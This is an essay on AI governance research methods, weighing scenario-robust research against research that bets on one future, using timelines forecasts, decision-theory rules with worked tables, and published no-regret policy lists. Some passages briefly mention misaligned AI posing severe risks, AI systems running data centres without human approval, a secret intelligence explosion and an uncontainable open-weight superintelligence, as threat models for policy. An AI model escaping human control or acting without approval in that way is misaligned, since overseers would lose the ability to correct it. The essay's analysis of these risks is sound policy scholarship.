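# Is AI governance research that holds up in every scenario worth less than research that bets on one?

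## The dispute over research that fits every scenario

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that could steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Researchers ask, for example, who should test a new AI model before its release, or how rival states could check that each keeps to a treaty. Much of this work concerns systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to make assumptions about the future, and they disagree about it a great deal. Some look for advice that would hold up however AI develops. Others reply that such advice ends up generic, and that a researcher does more good by preparing in depth for one possible future.

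In AI governance, a scenario is an internally consistent account of how AI and the world around it might develop. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five. They range from Slow Burn, in which progress slackens and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them and misaligned systems, which do not act as their makers intended, pose severe risks. GO-Science built the scenarios by combining six uncertainties, including how widely people adopt AI and how much nations cooperate. It did not estimate how likely each scenario is. It wanted departments to be able to run a draft policy through all five and see where it fails.

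Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. They are best given as probability distributions, because a single year leaves out most of what a forecaster thinks. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but his median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

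Takeoff is the period, fast or slow, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a very fast takeoff that AI systems drive by doing AI research themselves. Tom Davidson (2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in *Updates from METR report*, a comment on findings by the AI-testing nonprofit METR. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. The loop may still fail to accelerate, because experiments need computing power and extra labour can only partly make up for a shortage of it. AI could therefore automate all of AI research soon without causing an intelligence explosion, so Davidson treats timelines and takeoff as separate questions.

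A researcher might, for example, choose between two projects. A study of reporting duties would work out which accidents and alarming test results AI developers should have to report, to which office and how soon. A government would want those reports whether progress had stalled or an intelligence explosion was under way. An emergency protocol for a fast takeoff would specify who may order a company to halt a training run, on what evidence, and whom to call abroad. If takeoff turned out slow, hardly anyone would need the protocol.

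The reporting study is scenario-robust research, meaning that its conclusions stay useful, or at least harmless, in every scenario that people think plausible. The emergency protocol is one-scenario research because its value depends on a single premise about the future, which concerns the speed of takeoff more than its date. Comparing the two projects by expected value means multiplying what each would be worth in every scenario by the probability of that scenario and adding up the results.

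### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company reported that it had already met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, and a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

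*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Its results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) in April and May 2026. Respondents estimated when a commercially available AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that the milestone arrives before 2100. Both groups gave that assumption a probability of 80%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

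These dates refer to different milestones. March 2028 is a company's target for a system that works in one field under human supervision. The dates around 2050 are forecasts for the automation of nearly all office work, which counts as reached only once more than half of the panel agrees that it has been. Both could prove right, but only if some twenty years passed between the automation of AI research and that of other desk work, which would leave little room for an intelligence explosion.

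Differences of definition do not explain the whole spread. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The LEAP experts' survey answers imply only about a 20% chance of a similar milestone by 2039. Lifland and his co-authors, who belong to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI.

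In the summer, the group had judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its own scenario of a fast takeoff. Less than three months later, it put the speed-up caused by AI itself five months ahead of that scenario, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had examined the AI company Anthropic from inside and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before and that AI by then accounted for most of the speed-up.

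In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour. She calls the figure very uncertain. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. If the gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

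Outsiders will find it hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Davidson accepts the report as strong evidence for shorter timelines but thinks it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which "could still go either way". The later dates are open to question too, because the survey closed half a year before the METR report and similar forecasters have recently underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. That record is a reason to move the survey's medians earlier, though it doesn't by itself justify a date of 2027.

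The disagreement affects which research is worth starting. Ord's median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned is 2038. In Forethought's essay, he considers writing a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If we use the AI Futures Project's figure instead and treat the two milestones as equivalent, the book loses between a third and two thirds of its value from the chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2027 alone. A five-year programme of governance research would lose the same share.

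### The charge against scenario-robust research

Critics of research that holds up in every scenario can draw on an argument with five premises.

1. Scenario-robust advice must be acceptable in every scenario.
2. Few measures pass that test, and those few are weak or already agreed.
3. Work on one assumed future can go deeper.
4. A small share of research projects yields most of the value.
5. Researchers should maximise expected value.

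Therefore scenario-robust research is worth less than one-scenario research.

The argument combines views from the writers below. None of them makes all of it, and some would reject its conclusion.

The demand that advice be acceptable in every scenario comes from advocates of robust advice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes on AI policy, wrote in a retrospective quoted in the post *GPT2 five years on* that it is far better to advocate a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" than to bet confidently on ideas made for one. Part of his reason was that governments seldom give back a power once they have it, so a wrong bet is hard to undo. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* sets a looser test. It starts from the premise that neither AI expertise nor forecasting yields reliable predictions, and it proposes evaluating each strategy across several plausible futures.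 A strategy that does very well in four futures and badly in a fifth might rank first in such an evaluation, yet it would fail a test that requires advice to be acceptable in all of them. How strict the test should be depends on the decision rule, and advocates of robustness do not all adopt the same one.

Clark is also the best witness for the claim that robust measures are weak. In his newsletter, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, listed four things that he had advocated because they help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

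- outside testing and measurement of AI systems
- government monitoring of the economy
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity
- better security at the leading AI developers

Clark called the measures minimal "no regret" actions. Asking whether they would be enough if powerful systems came at the end of 2026 or in 2027, he answered "almost certainly not". He judged them insufficient in that scenario, but he did not say they were worth little, nor did he describe them as already agreed. He also hesitated over the alternative, because officials may stop listening to someone who warns loudly of a specific danger that then fails to appear.

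Conclusions that hold in every scenario tend to be general. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports in *The closing window for AI governance* that all its scenarios contain rapid transformation, whatever AI capabilities they assume, while regulation takes years. This describes a problem, but a regulator would need further assumptions to derive a specific rule from it. Whether all advice that holds in every scenario is this general is an empirical question that two examples cannot settle.

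The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) supports the claim that one-scenario work goes deeper. It describes testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The group found that many proposals for handling very capable AI "fall apart" under this test, which also exposes weak spots that the proposer can then repair. For the emergency protocol, the test would mean writing out the first week of a takeoff hour by hour, which might reveal that the official with the power to halt a training run has no way of learning that it has begun. However, the method rewards concreteness, and a researcher could write concrete stories for several quite different futures.

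Miles Brundage's *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* is an example of acting on one premise. In late 2024 he held it "almost certain" that developers would build and deploy AI that exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He concluded that anyone able to improve AI governance should do so immediately or within months, rather than plan for an effect several years off. His bet was more about timing than about which policies to pursue, since the comprehensive American regulation he wanted by the end of 2025 could also be useful in a slow takeoff.

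The premise that a few projects yield most of the value has the weakest support. Ord remarks in the Forethought essay that it is not uncommon for a person's best option to be several times better than the second best. This is a guess about one person's choices, and it doesn't show whether the best projects are those that hold up in every scenario or those that bet on one. If the reporting study were among the few that matter, the premise would count in its favour.

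Ord also reasons by expected value, as the last premise requires and as his calculation about the book shows. But he does not reach the charge's conclusion, since he wants people to take the whole range of possible dates seriously and not to plan for one. The British officials cannot apply the premise to the material in *AI Scenarios 2030*, because an expected value needs probabilities and they supply none. They hold that calculating probabilities does not resolve the problem under deep uncertainty.

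Even if all five premises are true, they don't establish how likely the chosen scenario is or what the research is worth if that scenario doesn't happen. If a fast takeoff is improbable enough, the emergency protocol could be far more thorough than the reporting study and still have lower expected value. The charge holds only if the gain in depth outweighs the risk of preparing for the wrong future.

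### Robust researchers or a robust field

The charge also doesn't specify whether each researcher should cover several scenarios or whether it is enough for the field's portfolio, all the projects that the field or a funder supports, to cover them. In the first case, the researcher behind the reporting study would also spend some months on a fast takeoff. In the second, one person could spend years on reporting duties while another worked only on emergency protocols, and neither would have to hedge. Ord leans towards the second arrangement when he asks funders and career advisers to look at the shape of the whole portfolio.

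Even if individual researchers do their best work by assuming a single future, it doesn't follow that the field should bet on one, because specialists with different premises can cover many scenarios between them. That works only if their premises really differ, and a report like METR's, which reaches all of them in the same week, may push them toward the same premises.

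## What robust can mean, and how the meanings disagree

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody knows which scenario will come true, and these rules can rank even three simple projects differently. Project A is the study of reporting duties, and project B is the emergency protocol for a fast takeoff. Project C is a plan for a national AI inspectorate, which would need a decade to recruit and train its staff and so would be useful mainly if takeoff were slow. The table gives each project an illustrative value in three scenarios, in arbitrary units, where zero means the project does no good. The column headings show the probability of each scenario.

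| Project | Fast (0.25) | Middle (0.45) | Slow (0.30) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret | Scenarios worth at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reporting duties | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 16 | 3 of 3 |
| B: fast-takeoff protocol | 20 | 2 | 0 | 5.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| C: slow institution-building | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.8 | 0 | 20 | 2 of 3 |

In the formulas below, v(a, s) is the value of project a in scenario s, and p(s) is the probability of that scenario.

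### Five rules for the same choice

The least controversial rule is dominance. Project d dominates project a if v(d, s) ≥ v(a, s) in every scenario and v(d, s) > v(a, s) in at least one. The economist Charles Manski (2026) reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated option. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls this rule the principle of admissibility and takes it from Abraham Wald. No project in the table dominates another, so the rule eliminates none of the three.

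Expected value, a criterion that Manski traces to the 1700s, favours the project with the largest sum Σₛ p(s) · v(a, s). For B the sum is 0.25 × 20 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.30 × 0 = 5.9, against 4.8 for C and 4 for A. B ranks first despite a 75% chance of being worth 2 or less. Savage's book shows that anyone whose preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected value with their own probabilities, which gives a modern justification for using personal probabilities in the sum.

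Maximin, which goes back to Wald (1950), requires no probabilities. It selects the project with the best worst case, maxₐ minₛ v(a, s). That project is A, which is worth 4 in every scenario, while B and C can both end up worthless.

Savage thought the maximin rule untenable and illustrated this with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Someone who follows maximin will replace the ladder however well it does in tests, because no test can entirely rule out a defect. A researcher who follows maximin would likewise stay with A after METR's report on Anthropic and any later evidence that left all three scenarios possible.

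Minimax regret, a rule from Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), compares each project with the best one for the scenario that occurs. If b(s) is the highest value that any project reaches in scenario s, the regret of project a is b(s) − v(a, s), and the rule selects the project whose largest regret is smallest: minₐ maxₛ [b(s) − v(a, s)]. In a fast takeoff, A is worth 4 and B is worth 20, so A's regret is 16. C's regret there is 20. B's largest regret is 10, in a slow takeoff, where C is best. Minimax regret therefore selects B, the bet on one scenario.

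That result may look odd for a rule meant to guard against uncertainty. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024), a paper on robust pricing, explains that maximin protects against bad scenarios, whereas minimax regret protects against missing the gains if conditions turn out well.

Climate policy offers an example based on real models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares emissions policies by how much regret each would leave if the model behind it turned out to be wrong. The policy that minimized the maximum regret made stringent cuts compared with the others considered. A robust choice can therefore be drastic, so robust advice doesn't have to be bland under every meaning of "robust".

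Satisficing, an idea from the social scientist Herbert Simon, sets a threshold t and chooses the project for which v(a, s) ≥ t in the largest share of scenarios. Martin Starr gave this version in 1963. It matters for policy because of robust decision making, a method for testing near-term strategies against very many plausible futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sets out the method. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine "robust satisficing" as the norm that goes with it.

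With a threshold of 2, A passes in all three scenarios and B and C pass in two each, so A ranks first. With a threshold of 5, A passes in none, while B and C pass in one each. The count also depends on how the analyst divides the future into scenarios. With the threshold at 2, splitting the slow scenario into one version with international cooperation and one without would raise C's pass rate from two thirds to three quarters and lower B's to a half, even though the projects are the same.

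### Where the rankings break down

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain such disagreements by three choices built into every rule:

- whether it looks at value itself, at regret or at passing a threshold
- which scenarios it takes into account
- how it combines the results

They tested the explanation on Adelaide's water supply, the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on the Rhine. If one option beats another in every scenario, all the rules rank the pair alike. Rankings become unstable when the order of the options changes from one scenario to the next, as it does with A, B and C. Research that bets on one scenario will, almost by definition, beat robust research in some scenarios and lose to it in others, so the choice of rule is likely to matter when comparing them.

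Another weakness of minimax regret is that its ranking of two projects can depend on a third. Without B in the table, A's largest regret would be 6 and C's would be 4, so C would rank higher. With B included, they are 16 and 20, so A ranks higher. Savage compares this to a customer who would have bought chicken but chooses duck after hearing that the butcher also has geese. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that firms competing for the same funds could exploit the effect. An applicant might improve a project's ranking by encouraging someone else to propose another.

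The same paper notes that a few scenarios usually determine the result. In the table, none of the largest regrets comes from the middle scenario, although it is the most probable. If a fast takeoff had a probability of only 1% and the other two scenarios were equally likely, minimax regret would still select B, even though B's expected value would fall to 1.2, compared with 6.9 for C.

Savage would defend minimax regret only where the most regret it allows is small compared with what the other options risk. Here it allows 10, half of the largest value in the table, while the other options risk 16 and 20. By 1971 he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. Minimax regret shows that robustness can favour a bet, but it gives a researcher little independent reason to choose B.

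### Hedges, open options and vague advice

People also use "robust" for three things that differ from all of these rules.

A hedge protects against one bad case. For a researcher who has chosen B, that case is a slow takeoff, in which the protocol is worthless. If value is proportional to effort, spending four fifths of the time on B and one fifth on C yields 16 in a fast takeoff, 2.4 in the middle scenario and 2 in a slow one. The mixture reaches the threshold of 2 in every scenario, which neither project does alone. It is still a bet, since about 70% of its expected value comes from the fast takeoff. Assuming proportionality also favors the mixture, because a fifth of a plan for an inspectorate may be worth nothing.

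Keeping options open means postponing a commitment or making one that can change. In *An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation*, Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2018) distinguish robustness, which they treat as insensitivity to future conditions, from adaptive strategies, which respond to those conditions. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) give the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall while limiting the cost.

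The value of waiting depends on when the information arrives. A researcher who learned the true scenario in time to choose the best project for it would have an expected value of 0.25 × 20 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.30 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 5.9 from starting B at once. But if a fast takeoff left no time to write the protocol or do any other project, waiting would produce nothing in that scenario, and its expected value would fall to 4.8.

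Advice is vague because of how it is worded, and advice that fits every scenario can still be specific. "Governments should prepare for advanced AI" fits every scenario because it leaves open what anyone should do, so nobody can fill in its row of the table. Reporting duties can apply just as widely and still name the office, the deadline and the penalty. But the critics' complaint about bland advice applies fully to maximin, which can favour near-empty work. A paper of general exhortation worth 1 in every scenario would lose whenever A is available, because A dominates it. If B and C were the only alternatives, maximin would favour the exhortation, since its worst case is 1 and theirs is 0.

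### The price of robustness

Robustness can reduce expected value. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim named this loss in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), a paper on optimisation problems with uncertain data. Their method lets a planner choose a degree of protection and see how much it lowers the best attainable result. For a choice among projects, the price of robustness is the highest expected value available minus that of the robust choice. A researcher who chooses A over B for its better worst case gives up 5.9 − 4 = 1.9, or 32% of B's expected value.

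A weaker guarantee gives up much less expected value. The mixture of four fifths B and one fifth C is worth at least 2 in every scenario, and its expected value is 5.68, so the guarantee lowers expected value by less than 4%. Almost all of the loss comes from raising the guarantee from 2 to 4. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. The mixture fits that definition, but A barely does.

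Having more options to combine can reduce how much one must give up for robustness. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared several decision rules on a simulated lake that pollution could suddenly ruin at an unknown concentration. They found robust strategies preferable when the uncertainty was deep and the decision maker had a rich enough set of policies to choose from. Someone who must pick a single whole project from the table has a more limited set than someone who can combine projects.

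The expected value lost by choosing A also depends on the figures used. If B were worth 12 in a fast takeoff instead of 20, its expected value would drop to 3.9 and C would become the best bet at 4.8. Choosing A would then lose 0.8, or a sixth of C's expected value. The loss of a third comes from the original figures, and nobody has measured the loss for actual governance research.

### When another rule is defensible

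One reason to abandon expected value is that nobody can justify the probabilities. Manski argues that a planner who finds no probability distribution credible can still choose reasonably by maximin or minimax regret, though nobody can then call the choice optimal. Advanced AI is an obvious candidate for this approach because forecasts of it differ so widely. Some critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject subjective estimates of AI risk as a guide to policy.

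But a method that leaves out probabilities still depends on judgement. Somebody must decide which scenarios belong on the list, and the 1% example shows that including a remote one can determine the choice. A rough probability at least makes that judgement explicit.

Savage offers a compromise for people who share values but disagree about probabilities. Each person calculates how much expected value each option would lose compared with that person's favourite, and the group chooses the option whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose one forecaster gives the fast, middle and slow scenarios 35%, 45% and 20%, and another gives them 5%, 45% and 50%. A loses 3.9 compared with B under the first forecast and 2.8 compared with C under the second. The largest losses are 3.9 for A, 4.9 for B and 4.1 for C, so the group chooses A. This is a respectable argument for robust research when people must act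 together, as a government advisory panel must, but a weaker one for a lone researcher, who doesn't need to satisfy both forecasters. Savage admits that the rule is undemocratic, because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or twenty.

Another reason for caution is the risk of ruin. McPhail and colleagues recommend more risk-averse rules where failure would be severe, such as a city running out of water. In AI governance, Clark's point about governments keeping powers would apply to an emergency power acquired for a takeoff that never comes.

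Expected value accounts for such harm if the table includes it. If the protocol did damage worth −10 in a slow takeoff, B's expected value would fall from 5.9 to 2.9, below both alternatives. A separate rule is needed only if the loss is so final that no finite number can represent it. A research project that comes to nothing falls far short of that. The outcome that would ruin everyone is a catastrophe caused by AI, and if that is most likely in a fast takeoff, an aversion to ruin gives more weight to the one scenario in which B is very useful.

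Some people also dislike unknown odds in themselves. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article describes people who would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix. Manski takes from Ellsberg the word "ambiguity" for uncertainty without probabilities. Aversion to ambiguity favours A, because A's value is the same whatever the odds.

But two ambiguous bets can cancel each other's ambiguity. Again assuming that value is proportional to effort, putting a third of the effort into B and two thirds into C yields 6.7 in a fast or slow takeoff and 3.3 in the middle scenario. The unknown odds between fast and slow no longer matter, and the mixture does better than A unless the middle scenario has a probability above 80%. Two researchers who each work on one project can produce this mixture together if their efforts are in the right proportion.

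### Risk aversion in a large field

Risk aversion, the preference for a safe return over a gamble with a higher average, makes sense for personal money because extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty. An altruistic researcher cares about the total good that the field achieves, and one project changes that total so little that the value of additional good hardly declines.

Risk aversion about a field's total achievement gives one researcher among hundreds very little reason to play safe, though someone who makes up most of a field does have reason to. A considerable degree of risk aversion would be to value every doubling of the total equally, so that value is the logarithm of the total. If everyone else's work adds up to 1,000 units, the gamble on B is then as good as a certain gain of 5.87 units, barely below its expected value of 5.9 and well above the 4 units from A.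 If everyone else's work adds up to only 5 units, B is as good as a certain gain of 3.7, so A is better.

A researcher may still have personal reasons for caution, such as a contract that ends before a bet on one scenario could prove useful. Those reasons affect which project is better for the researcher, but they don't make the safe project more useful to anyone else.

The stronger reply is that researchers' results may rise and fall together. Suppose most of the field has prepared for a fast takeoff, so that everyone else's work will be worth 1,500 in the fast scenario, 1,000 in the middle one and 500 in the slow one. Under the same logarithmic valuation, additional good then matters most in the slow scenario, where the field has achieved least. C becomes the best project and B the worst, even though the researcher's share of the field is as small as before.

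## Is advice that fits every scenario bound to be generic?

Several published lists of recommendations provide a way to check the charge's first two premises, especially the claim that the few measures acceptable in every scenario are weak or already agreed. A fair test is whether a recommendation is specific enough about who should do what that an outsider could later check whether they did it. A general call for governments to prepare fails this test. A rule that companies may not dismiss an employee who reports a danger to a regulator passes, although lawyers would still have to settle which dangers count.

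### What two opposed camps agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what two groups agree on even though their disagreement is among the sharpest in the field. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth like that which followed electricity or the internet, and think people will still outperform the best AI systems in many jobs 50 years from now. The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted the points they shared, six of which concern policy.

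| Agreement | What the authors ask for | Generic or specific |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved | Research on making AI behave as intended, in four named areas; treating every system as possibly misaligned | Partly specific |
| AI must not control critical systems | No autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions | Specific |
| Transparency, auditing and reporting | Compulsory disclosure of safety measures; independent audits during and after training; protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Specific |
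| Government capacity | More technical expertise in government to follow the AI industry | Generic |
| Diffusion | Letting AI spread through the economy, with government help | Generic |
| No secret intelligence explosion | Governments on the lookout; rapid disclosure of capability trends, safety techniques and incidents | Specific |

The advice on government capacity doesn't specify a budget, a size or an agency. The advice on diffusion is even weaker, because it comes with a caveat against pushing AI into everything as fast as possible, which leaves governments little to act on.

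The ban on AI control of critical systems is much bolder. A company whose AI systems ran its research and data centres without human approval would break it, and OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by 2028 may bring the company close to doing so. The ban covers only current systems, and *AI 2027* allows in a footnote that people might hand over important decisions later, once they have rigorously shown that a system is aligned or under control.

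None of the six agreements names an office, a deadline or a penalty, so each would need more work before it could become law. But three of them go well beyond a call to prepare.

The agreement about a secret intelligence explosion is the most surprising of these, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an intelligence explosion at all. They think outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, would hold back AI systems that improve themselves. They signed anyway, and the essay gives a reason that works for both camps. Secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination however transformative AI becomes, and the same disclosures are useful even if no explosion happens. A footnote suggests another reason, which is that watching for an explosion would reveal the evidence that most threatens their view. It quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and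 that this is more likely if AI systems do achieve self-improvement.

A measure can be robust even if most of its value lies in one scenario, because it only has to be acceptable in the others. Watching for a secret intelligence explosion, for example, is very valuable if one occurs and costs little if none does. Some critics mistakenly expect a robust measure to be equally useful in every scenario.

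### A forecast that both camps shared

The essay also contains a joint forecast by both groups that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They wrote that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people doing most of the work and AI systems unable to discover new science independently.

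The part of the forecast about science failed within a year. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The same month, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many results in computer science relied. Most people consider theoretical computer science a science, and the forecast made no exception for it, though a defender could reply that mathematics needs no laboratory and that biology may take longer.

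Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had accepted the forecast "only barely". Their median dates for such human-level AI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so each thought an earlier arrival quite possible. Two people can agree that something will "probably" not happen when one puts the chance at 45% and the other at 2%. Such agreement can also end quickly. By November 2026 Lifland's group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with early 2029 looking like 2025.

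Each camp had its own reasons for expecting a few quiet years. Narayanan and Kapoor believed that advances in AI methods change the outside world slowly. *AI 2027* had recently moved its dates back, partly because of events since its publication. When two forecasters err in the same direction for different reasons, their agreement looks like confirmation, and neither can correct the other. Any search for common ground has this weakness, because it removes the errors that one side makes and the other notices but leaves the errors that both make.

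The mistaken forecast did little damage to the six policy agreements, because none of them depends on it, and faster progress makes auditing and disclosure more urgent. But it may explain why the essay contains nothing like the emergency protocol, which names an official who can halt a training run. People who expect several quiet years have little reason to put such a measure on a joint list.

### Why a compromise on open models may fail

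Narayanan and Kapoor had gone further into policy seven months earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want policymakers to prefer measures that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out false. Part of their argument is that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licence requirement that makes sense only if one expects superintelligence would fail that standard even if superintelligence arrived.

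They recommend resilience, by which they mean the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong, and divide the measures that promote it into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- Building the means for good policy, through research funding, transparency rules, expertise in government and AI literacy
- Direct safeguards, including early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and compulsory reporting of harmful events
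- Spreading AI and the power to regulate it, through competition, open model releases and several regulators instead of one

*AI as Normal Technology* calls its measures for democracy, policy capacity and direct safeguards "no regret" because they help whatever the future of AI. The measures for democracy are very generic, while the direct safeguards are specific, and one of them is the subject of the reporting study. The "no regret" label alone therefore does not show how much a recommendation requires.

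Spreading AI widely is different, because it would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in the first case, wide access lets defenders use the same tools as attackers and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it afterwards, so if superintelligence is possible, developers could release a system that no one can contain.

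The opposite policy is non-proliferation, which limits how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. It includes export controls, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. If a handful of companies held all the powerful systems, governments could watch them. In a normal world, the same policy would concentrate the market, and a flaw in one dominant model would expose every application built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to computer worms in the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

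They conclude that compromise between the two policies is unlikely to work. Suppose the United States banned open releases of its most capable models while developers elsewhere continued to publish theirs. If superintelligence is coming, one foreign release might be enough to put it beyond anyone's control. If AI is a normal technology, the ban would still leave a few companies in control of the American market. The compromise would therefore do much of the harm of a full restriction while providing little of its protection.

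The argument is strong for measures that work only when they are nearly complete. It is weaker for delays, as Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing indicates. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. They estimate that restrictions can gain a few months at most. A few months would be useful in either scenario, so a short delay might be a workable compromise.

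Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could enforce non-proliferation, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If they are right, the dilemma partly disappears, since an unenforceable policy would also fail in a world with superintelligence. The dilemma remains only for people who think restrictions could hold for long enough to matter.

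Despite their preference for robust policies, they advise governments to pursue open releases and competition "cautiously" for now and to be ready to change course. That is a conditional bet on their own view of the future, which suggests that robust measures don't answer every question a government faces. The lists of common ground don't address whether to allow open releases of very capable models, one of the largest questions in AI policy. This gap is a better objection to robust advice than the complaint that it is vague.

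### How far no-regret lists can go

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, RAND, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies for the United States, then identifies several no-regret steps as the initial foundations of a comprehensive strategy. These steps have to be worth taking whichever strategy the government later adopts, which is a different test from being useful however AI develops. They also leave open the choice among the six strategies, where most of the disagreement lies.

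Other RAND work is closer to the generic advice that critics have in mind. *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, a RAND newsletter about Mazarr's research, includes advice to build AI competence in the public sector, spread AI skills through society and cut bureaucracy. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile polarised camps and identify two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: conditions in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI systems, and a global security order stable enough to let them build those conditions. Almost anyone would share both goals. They could guide research, but a minister could not act on them directly.

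The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, took the opposite approach in August 2026. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The institute was unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. It therefore looked for preparations that would be worthwhile either way and set five criteria. A measure had to:

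- target only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse

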